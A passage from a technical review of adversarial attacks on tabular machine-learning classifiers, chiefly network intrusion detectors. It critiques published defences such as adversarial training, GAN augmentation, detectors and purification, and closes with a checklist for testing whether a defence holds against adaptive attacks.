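where h_l(x) is the layer's output for the original row and h_l(x') its output for the altered one. A score of 0.12 means that the attack moves the layer's output by 12% of its size. The total loss combines several terms:

L = L_CE + 0.2 L_aux + L_GA + 0.5 L_FS + 0.3 Σ w_l LVS_l

L_CE is the classification loss on original and altered rows. L_aux trains a small classifier on each hidden layer, L_GA penalises differences between the loss gradients at the original and altered versions of a row, and L_FS penalises changes in the last hidden layer. The weights w_l are also learned during training and are meant to concentrate the penalty on the most vulnerable layers.

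The researchers tested a network with two hidden layers on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of benign and malicious network flows, with standardised features. During training, ε rose gradually from near 0 to 0.3. The accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Unmodified | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial, without the layer penalty | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
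| LARAR | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

LARAR raises accuracy by a little over four points under each attack and increases training time by 18%. The paper reports the gain as 11 to 16%, relative to the low starting accuracy. The detector still misclassifies most altered rows. Because there are only two classes, always choosing the more common one would be right at least half the time, and no perturbation could change that choice. All three networks do worse than this under every attack.

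Even these accuracies may be too high. PGD had the step-size problem described earlier, with ten steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3, and it did less damage than one-step FGSM against both defended networks. Training used examples generated with the same PGD settings, so the network may also have learned from weak attacks. The attacks had no domain constraints either, so many of the altered flows may be impossible.

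The learned weights are also a problem. The vulnerability score is never negative, so the optimiser can always reduce the total loss by lowering w_l. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19. Once a weight is negative, larger movements in that layer reduce the loss, which is the opposite of the term's purpose. The final values are also poor evidence about the layers, because the Adam optimiser moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step when its gradient keeps the same sign. Twenty passes of about 1,030 batches each, at a rate of 0.001, would take any such weight from 1 to about −19.6.

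The layers became more stable, with scores falling from 0.156 to 0.125 and from 0.172 to 0.114. The classification loss and the penalty on the last layer could have caused this without the adaptive weights. A layer penalty remains plausible, but a sound test would use weights that stay positive and have a fixed sum. For now, a defender would do better to use the extra training time to train against a stronger attack.

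### Training on rows from a generator

The detector in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* learns from synthetic examples of rare intrusions. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces rows and a discriminator that tries to distinguish them from real ones. The boundary-seeking version weights each row by

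w(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate that the row is real. The aim is to produce rows about which the discriminator is unsure.

The researchers used 78 features from CIC-IDS2017 and trained a separate GAN generator for each of three attack classes. They used the generated rows to bring each class up to 6,000 training rows, from 1,565 for botnet traffic, 1,744 for web attacks and 29 for infiltration. Macro-F1, the average F1 across all eight traffic classes, rose from 83.0% to 86.5%. Most of this gain came from web attacks, whose F1 rose from 29% to 61%. However, a random forest trained without added data reached a macro-F1 of 96.1%, so the GAN was not needed for good detection on unperturbed traffic.

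The robustness result is harder to interpret. The study replaces the real test rows of a class with generated ones and computes

performance drop = (F1 on real rows − F1 on generated rows) / F1 on real rows

The models without augmentation failed completely, which is a drop of 100%. The augmented TabTransformer has a drop of −24.75% on botnet traffic, meaning that it did better on the generated rows than on the real ones. Its F1 was 0.59 on real botnet rows and, by this formula, about 0.74 on generated ones.

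This doesn't show that attacks fail against the model. The same generator supplied almost three-quarters of the model's botnet training rows, so the model had already trained on rows similar to the test rows. The generator also learned from its discriminator, not from the finished detector, and the study describes no step that optimises rows to fool the detector. The generator doesn't start from a real malicious flow and change it within a set limit, so its rows are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

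The measure also favours models that perform poorly on real traffic. F1 cannot exceed 1, so a model with an F1 of 0.95 on real rows can't have a drop below about −5%. An augmented MLP had a drop of −337.5% on infiltration, which is possible only if its F1 on real rows was at most 0.23. A more negative drop is therefore not evidence of greater robustness.

In a more informative variant of the experiment, the researchers trained TabTransformer with GAN rows for botnet traffic and web attacks, but with noisy copies of real rows for infiltration. Its drop on generated rows was −25% for botnet traffic and −1% for web attacks, but 100% for infiltration. The defence worked only where the training and test rows came from the same source. Similarly, networks trained on random noise still failed against FGSM, and malware detectors did best when the training budget resembled what attackers do to real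 files. Gains tend to be largest when the test attack matches the training attack, so a defence needs testing with attacks that were not used in training. The TabTransformer study recommends FGSM, PGD or an independent generator.

Boundary-seeking augmentation is therefore best seen as a way to detect rare classes of ordinary traffic, though its effect on false alarms depends on the model. When small random noise was added to benign flows, the augmented TabTransformer misclassified 1.5–2.9% of them. Augmentation raised a decision tree's rate from 10–12% to 37–49%.

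### Changing the examples that a foundation model reads

The labelled rows that a tabular foundation model reads alongside each new row are its context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares two ways to harden such models. Adversarial fine-tuning is ordinary adversarial training of the weights. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

min_{δ*} E[ max_δ L(h(x + δ | X + δ*, Y), y) ]

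Here h is the foundation model, X and Y are the rows and labels in the context, and δ* is the defender's change to those rows.

The procedure divides the context into parts. If there are five, the model reads four as examples while an attack perturbs the fifth. The perturbed rows keep their correct labels and replace the originals, so the model reads them as examples when the attack moves to the next part. Over several rounds, the context fills with altered rows that target the model's current weaknesses. Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the changes cannot accumulate beyond the budget.

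The defence used a budget of 0.3 and the test attack, CAA, used 0.5, on the assumption that the attacker could see the context. On the loan data, changing the context raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, and it generally worked better than fine-tuning. The paper notes that adversarially trained STG reaches 81.5% on the same data. The closest match in TabularBench, an STG model with CTGAN data, reaches 81.2% but rejects about 58% of good loans. The foundation model may therefore be less far behind STG than the gap between 41.2% and 81.5% suggests.

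The experiments covered phishing, loans and intensive care but no network traffic, because CTU has 756 columns and these models accept at most 500. Most flow tables are narrow enough, so the size of the context may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers could use at most 10,000 rows, and at CTU's natural proportions only 74 would be botnet traffic. A defender would have to include more malicious rows than that and then check the false alarms on realistic traffic.

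### Replacing the model

If one kind of network is fragile, another kind of model may resist better. The same paper ran CAA against undefended trees and foundation models, again measuring recall on the class that matters most:

| Model | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.9% → 48.3% | 64.6% → 27.5% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 97.4% → 16.3% | 67.9% → 10.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
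| TabPFN, version 2 | 97.1% → 25.2% | 59.7% → 9.0% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 96.7% → 20.2% | 59.6% → 10.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| STG | 93.3% → 56.9% | 66.0% → 52.6% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Replacing a neural network with trees does not by itself protect against attack. STG, a neural network, kept the highest recall under attack on all three datasets, while XGBoost lost more than 80 points on phishing. Trees have no gradient, so only the search half of CAA could attack them, and a longer search might lower their recall further.

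Chen and colleagues' method trains robust trees by assuming that an attacker can push any row within ε of a split's threshold to either side, and choosing the split that best separates the classes in the worst case. Its gain on the motor-current data was modest. Robust trees suit a detector with a moderate number of flow features, particularly if its operators need readable rules and know roughly how far an intruder can move each feature. However, the method doesn't account for the fact that extra packets add bytes, so it may guard against impossible combinations of features and needlessly lose accuracy on clean data.

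Kernel machines are another option, because they lost accuracy more gradually in the tests by Yadav and colleagues. Standard versions compare each new flow with many stored ones, so they are poorly suited to a busy network link. They are more practical for a small sensor table, or as a slower second check on flows that a fast detector classifies with low confidence.

Adversarial training with valid malicious flows is the best-supported choice for a detector that is already a neural network. TabularBench supports trying STG and VIME first, and avoiding TabNet unless it performs well both with a new threshold and under a longer attack. Synthetic data are worth adding when malicious examples are scarce, as long as analysts can handle the number of false alarms. Changing the context makes sense for a team that already uses a foundation model and cannot retrain it. A team whose random forest performs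 well has less reason to switch to a network, and can begin by attacking the forest with a long search under the team's own traffic constraints.

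## Detecting perturbed records, and testing whether a defence holds

A defender cannot always retrain the classifier. They may have bought it from a supplier, or may lack the malicious examples that adversarial training needs. They can instead add a separate check that computes a suspicion score d(x) for each row. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the defender rejects the row or passes it to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more perturbed rows but also raises more false alarms.

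### Rejecting rows that break the rules

The simplest check rejects any row that violates a domain constraint, such as one whose mean packet size exceeds its maximum. It needs no training, and exact rules cause no false alarms. It would have stopped every row that PGD produced on the loan data. But attacks such as CAA are designed to produce rows that satisfy the known rules, so the check cannot catch them.

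In intrusion detection, the check can only catch someone who edits the numbers after the flow is sent, because any flow an intruder really sends produces numbers that are arithmetically consistent. The check is more useful for sensor data, where an attacker may be able to edit the recorded values.

Rules learned from data are riskier filters because genuine rows can break them too, as many did with CaFA's rules on the bank data.

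### Rows that do not fit their predicted class

An autoencoder can detect unusual combinations for which nobody has written a rule. An encoder E compresses the row and a decoder G rebuilds it. The suspicion score is the reconstruction error:

r(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖

Suppose an autoencoder has learned that scaled bytes equal scaled packets plus 0.20, and that duration can take any value. The malicious flow from the FGSM example, (0.40, 0.30, 0.50), fits this pattern, so its reconstruction error is zero. FGSM changed it to (0.35, 0.35, 0.45), which the autoencoder reconstructs as (0.35, 0.30, 0.50). The error is 0.07, so a threshold of 0.05 would catch it.

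Itzhakev and colleagues train one autoencoder for each class and check each row with the autoencoder for the class the model predicts. They tested this on tree-based models with two query attacks and five transfer attacks. With their threshold, the autoencoders flagged 0.2 to 3.8% of genuine rows.

The autoencoders detected from 0 to 100% of altered rows. Of the three datasets, the closest to flow records describes video broadcasts over a network. The autoencoders flagged 85 to 100% of the altered rows there, except for those that the boundary attack, one of the two query attacks, had moved into one of the classes. They missed all of those. On data about Twitter users, they caught all of HopSkipJump's rows in one class for two of the target models, but none in the other class for any model. Averaging over classes would have hidden these failures.

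The researchers also use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to check how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. The check flags a row if any feature's contribution lies outside the range for genuine rows of the predicted class. For a random forest on the video data, it flagged none of the rows from three transfer attacks but 69% and 79% of those from two others. On intensive-care data, it never flagged more than 29%. False alarms are also likely in tables with many features, because one slightly unusual contribution is enough to flag a genuine row.

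A defender can check consistency between features more directly by predicting one column from the others and flagging values far from the predictions. Itzhakev and colleagues train regression models that a defender could use for this, but they use them to make attacks more coherent. If the attacker has similar models, the altered rows will probably pass this check.

Wang and colleagues designed MANDA for intrusion detection. It checks whether the classifier's prediction disagrees with the class suggested by the row's position among the training data. It also measures how much the classifier's confidence varies when the row changes slightly, since many adversarial examples lie just across a decision boundary. A logistic regression combines the two signals into a decision. Wang and colleagues reported higher accuracy than statistical baselines on NSL-KDD and on handwritten digits. But Meskini,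 Alcaraz and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* that this evaluation covered only white-box attacks.

### Cleaning the row first

Other defences, such as feature squeezing, are designed to remove the perturbation. Feature squeezing reduces precision, for example by rounding each value in a column to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. On a column scaled from 0 to 1, the levels are 0.067 apart, so rounding often removes a change of 0.02, but it also removes genuine differences of that size. The defender can classify the rounded row, or compare the predictions before and after rounding and flag the row if they differ too much.

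Rounding the data can do more harm than the attack. When Meskini and colleagues rounded altered data from electric-vehicle charging stations to 16 levels, the F1 score of a CatBoost anomaly detector under PGD fell from 0.76 to 0.28.

Purification uses a trained model to rebuild a clean version of the row. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. To purify a row, the defender first adds noise:

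x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original row remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the attacker's perturbation with it. The perturbation survives if a is too close to 1, but if a is too small, too little of the row remains for the model to reconstruct it accurately. A model trained mostly on benign traffic might rebuild a rare intrusion as a benign flow, and the classifier would then miss it.

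There is little evidence for diffusion-based purification on flow records. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) describe it as promising in *AMDS* but do not include it in their comparison. A related system, TND, flags suspicious rows and then cleans them with a denoising autoencoder. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) report in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that TND detects specific attacks with little computation, but that it can misclassify benign traffic and needs manual threshold adjustments.

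### Combining signals in several stages

AMDS, the system that Olukola and Rahimi propose, uses six classifiers, five of which are not neural networks. It combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = αH + βD + γA

H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is high when the classifiers together are unsure. D measures disagreement among them, and A is the row's Mahalanobis distance from benign training traffic. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. The system uses weights learned from shifts in the data if A exceeds 0.5, and weights learned from gradient-based and similar attacks otherwise. To save computation, it first clears any row that the classifiers label confidently and with little disagreement.

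The test of AMDS used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of network flows with 77 features, and seven attacks. Five were FGSM, two forms of PGD, Carlini–Wagner and SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. The other two were "injection", which adds random noise to the features, and "morphing", which adds a constant offset. AMDS separated altered from clean rows with an average AUC of 0.942. Its classification accuracy averaged 84.8% over the seven attacks, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary vote of the six classifiers.

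AMDS's whole gain came from random noise, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%, and the offset, where it rose from 49.1% to 55.2%. Average accuracy under the other five attacks fell from 92.5% to 91.0%. AMDS therefore seems to help mainly against general fragility. On clean data, its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary vote. On UNSW-NB15, it made almost no difference under attack (52.7% compared with 52.9%).

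The detection rates reported for AMDS also conflict with its AUC. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold so that 10% of clean validation rows would raise an alarm. In the robustness test, AMDS flagged only 2.4% of rows altered by FGSM and 1.8% of those altered by the ℓ∞ form of PGD, so it would flag a clean row more often than an attacked one. Yet the reported AUC is 0.943 for both attacks. A detector that catches 2.4% of altered rows at a 10% false-alarm rate can have an AUC of at most 0.1 × 0.024 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.902. The early clearing step may explain the conflict, because it would let altered rows through before the system computes their score.

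### Adding noise to mislead an attacker

Ennaji and colleagues propose Adaptive Feature Poisoning, a defence against attackers who learn about a detector by probing it. The system monitors response time and processor load for sudden changes that might indicate probing. To make the attacker's observations unreliable, it then adds random noise to the traffic features that have moved furthest from their usual values, before the classifier reads them.

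They tested it on a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Accuracy rose under all three attacks, but the share of malicious flows that the detector caught fell:

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after defence | Recall on malicious flows, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow probing for sensitive features | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
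| Search along the decision boundary | 17.0% → 90.0% | 10% → 1% |

Of the 1,314,720 test flows, 143,849 were malicious. A program that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 89.06%, the same as the defended detector in the probing test. The defence therefore appears to have restored accuracy by making the detector label almost every flow benign, which is a failure for an NIDS.

The paper also reports 99.25% accuracy when the defence activates only on suspicion. In that test it altered 100 flows, fewer than one in 10,000, and the accuracy matches that of the undefended detector without an attack. The result shows that a defence that rarely activates does little harm to ordinary traffic, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the defence protects against attacks.

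### What broader comparisons found

Meskini and colleagues compared six anomaly detection models, four based on trees and two on neural networks, trained on two sensor datasets. One has six features of electric-vehicle charging sessions, and the other has 11 features from a simulated clean room, including temperature, humidity and gas readings. They built four gradient attacks on a substitute network, changing only continuous features and keeping values within valid ranges. On the charging data, PGD reduced the share of anomalies that CatBoost detected from 92% to 75% at ε = 0.21 and to 51% at ε = 0.91.

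The table gives the F1 scores for recognising altered rows. The ranges cover the four attacks and, for squeezing and MANDA, the six target models.

| Detector | Charging sessions | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, smoothing or binning | 0.08–0.52 | 0.00–0.79 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Reconstruction error from a GAN | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| MANDA, reimplemented | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
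| Neural network trained on altered rows | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| CatBoost trained on altered rows | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

For comparison, flagging every row would give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the rows were altered. Meskini and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail when the defender doesn't know the model and the attack in advance. MANDA's poor result may be partly due to the reimplementation and the change of data. But a defender who adopts a published method also has to apply it to new data, so the comparison is still relevant.

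CatBoost did well even on attacks missing from its training data, and it took less than a tenth of a millisecond per row. However, all four attacks use a neural network's gradients, and two are closely related to PGD. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks that don't use gradients, or gradual changes in the data.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran a larger comparison on flow records from several networks, testing 15 intrusion detectors against eight attacks built on a neural network and transferred to the other models. Combining ordinary models in an ensemble gave little protection. Attacks still succeeded 52 to 60% of the time on average, and PGD succeeded 98% of the time. Alatawi then trained the models on altered flows labelled "adversarial", a third class alongside "normal" and "attack".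 This reduced the average success rate to 25%, and an ensemble of boosted trees trained in the same way reduced it to 3%.

The paper gives two baselines for that improvement, 41% and 56%, and the second fits its other figures. Average recall on malicious flows fell from 87% to 67% when 47% of those flows were altered, which implies that about 56% of the altered flows escaped detection.

The 3% is an average over attacks that the ensemble had seen in training. Seven of these attacks never succeeded, but ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, succeeded 27% of the time. A defence with a low average can therefore be seriously vulnerable to a particular attack, even one it was trained on.

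A second classifier identified which attack had produced each altered flow with 97% accuracy. Alatawi infers from this that the attacks leave recognisable patterns. FGSM, for example, moves many columns by exactly the same amount. A detector that learns such patterns may be recognising the attack software. In a real attack, the monitoring program would count the packets as usual, so the features would not contain these patterns. Alatawi altered feature values and sent no traffic, so the test cannot show how much of the protection would remain against real attacks. CatBoost's 0.99 on the clean-room data could have the same explanation if the attacks produced decimal values that the sensors never report.

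### When almost every flow is genuine

Altered rows made up about 14% of Alatawi's test data. On a real network they would probably be far rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one flow in 10,000 is perturbed, and a detector catches 95% of perturbed flows and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million flows:

- 100 flows are perturbed, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 flows are not perturbed, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

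That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. For true and false alarms to be equal in number, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its original value.

The published thresholds are far from this. If one flow in 10,000 is perturbed, the 10% false-alarm rate chosen for AMDS would give over 1,000 false alarms for each true one, even if the system caught 95% of perturbed flows. The false-alarm rates of Itzhakev and colleagues' autoencoders would give between 20 and 380, even with perfect detection. A detector with an F1 of 0.99 could still give about 101, because precision and recall of 99% on a test set where half the rows are perturbed imply a false-alarm rate of 1%.

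Blocking every flagged flow would therefore mostly disrupt legitimate users. A detector can still be useful if an alarm only sends the flow to a slower second classifier, or if the defender counts alarms for each machine. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a machine that sends 200 flows should have about two flagged, so 20 would deserve attention. But false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual but harmless device produces many unusual flows. The defender should measure this clustering on ordinary traffic before setting a limit on alarms per machine.

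### Attacking the classifier and the defence together

All the detection rates so far, apart from two tests of AMDS, come from attacks that ignored the detector. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For a classifier f with a detector d, the attacker must find a valid change within the budget that satisfies both conditions:

f(x') ≠ y and d(x') ≤ τ

One way to search for it is to maximise

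L(f(x'), y) − λ · max(0, d(x') − τ)

The second term penalises rows that the detector would flag, much as CPGD penalises broken rules. The evaluator should try several values of λ, which sets the weight of the penalty.

In the autoencoder example, FGSM needed a budget of just over 0.044 to fool the linear classifier, but the autoencoder caught the result at 0.05 because packets and bytes moved in opposite directions. An adaptive attacker can avoid this by raising both by the same amount and shortening the duration. At ε = 0.09, the row (0.40, 0.30, 0.50) becomes (0.31, 0.39, 0.59). The classifier scores this row at −0.025 and labels it benign, and the reconstruction error is still zero. The smallest budget for an attack with zero error is 0.08, so the detector nearly doubles the change the attacker needs but does not prevent the attack. Whether that is enough depends on what changes an intruder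 can make to real traffic.

The right measure is the escape rate, the share of attacked rows that fool the classifier and also pass the detector. If an ordinary attack on 1,000 correctly classified malicious flows fools the classifier on 600, and the detector flags 570 of those, the escape rate is 3%. An adaptive attack might fool the classifier on only 400, of which the detector flags 120. Its escape rate is 28%, even though it fools the classifier less often.

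Defences without a separate detector need to be tested the same way. For an adversarially trained network, the evaluator runs a strong attack on the final weights, including a long gradient-free search. If a defence adds random noise, the attack should average over many draws, since a single query may give a misleading result. If it rounds the inputs, the attack needs to use search because rounding leaves no useful gradient.

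An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Olukola and Rahimi tested two attacks designed to lower AMDS's suspicion score. Neither lowered it, and the stronger one succeeded only 4.2% of the time. They suggest that the attacker's goals may conflict, but caution that testing two attacks does not guarantee robustness. A weak search is at least as plausible an explanation, because the undefended ensemble kept 95.8% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 94.4% for AMDS.

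To check the attack, the evaluator first switches off the detector and confirms that the attack breaks the ordinary classifier. The evaluator then switches the detector back on and raises the perturbation budget until it is large enough to turn the row into a genuine benign one that the detector accepts. The attack should then succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, the test is invalid and the defence has not passed.

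### A test for any defence

The same test applies to defences based on training, detection or cleaning. Before running it, the defender should write down the largest acceptable escape rate, the budget an intruder could realistically use, and the number of false alarms analysts can handle each day. Otherwise, the defender could easily choose limits afterwards that let the defence pass.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts as failure |
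|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | Attack the classifier and the defence together, with several starting points and long searches | The escape rate exceeds the limit or is about as high as without the defence |
| Several budgets | Increase ε from almost nothing to beyond the realistic maximum | The escape rate exceeds the limit at any realistic budget |
| Noise control | Add random changes of the same size to benign and malicious rows | The defence helps only against noise, or flags noisy rows about as often as attacked ones |
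| Unseen attacks | Leave a whole family of attacks out of training and tuning | Protection disappears for that family |
| Clean data | Use later, unmodified traffic in its natural proportions | False alarms exceed the limit, or the system misses many more ordinary intrusions than before |
| Traffic classes | Report escapes and false alarms separately for each class | Any class that matters exceeds its limit |

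A failure in any row of the table is enough to reject the defence for that use, because an attacker could exploit it to evade the detector even if the average result is good.

The budget test needs many values because a detector may be weakest in the middle of the range. Very small changes seldom fool the classifier, and very large ones are often easy to flag. A mid-sized change may be large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to pass the detector.

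The unseen attacks should work differently from those used in training. Training on PGD and testing on a version with momentum is a weak test, since both follow the same gradients. It is better to train on gradient attacks and test with a genetic search or with traffic reshaped by hand.

Reporting results by traffic class matters most when one kind of intrusion dominates the data. Suppose a test set holds 900 altered flood flows and 100 altered infiltration flows. A system that catches all the flood flows and none of the infiltration flows has a detection rate of 90%, but it misses every intruder who uses infiltration to steal data.
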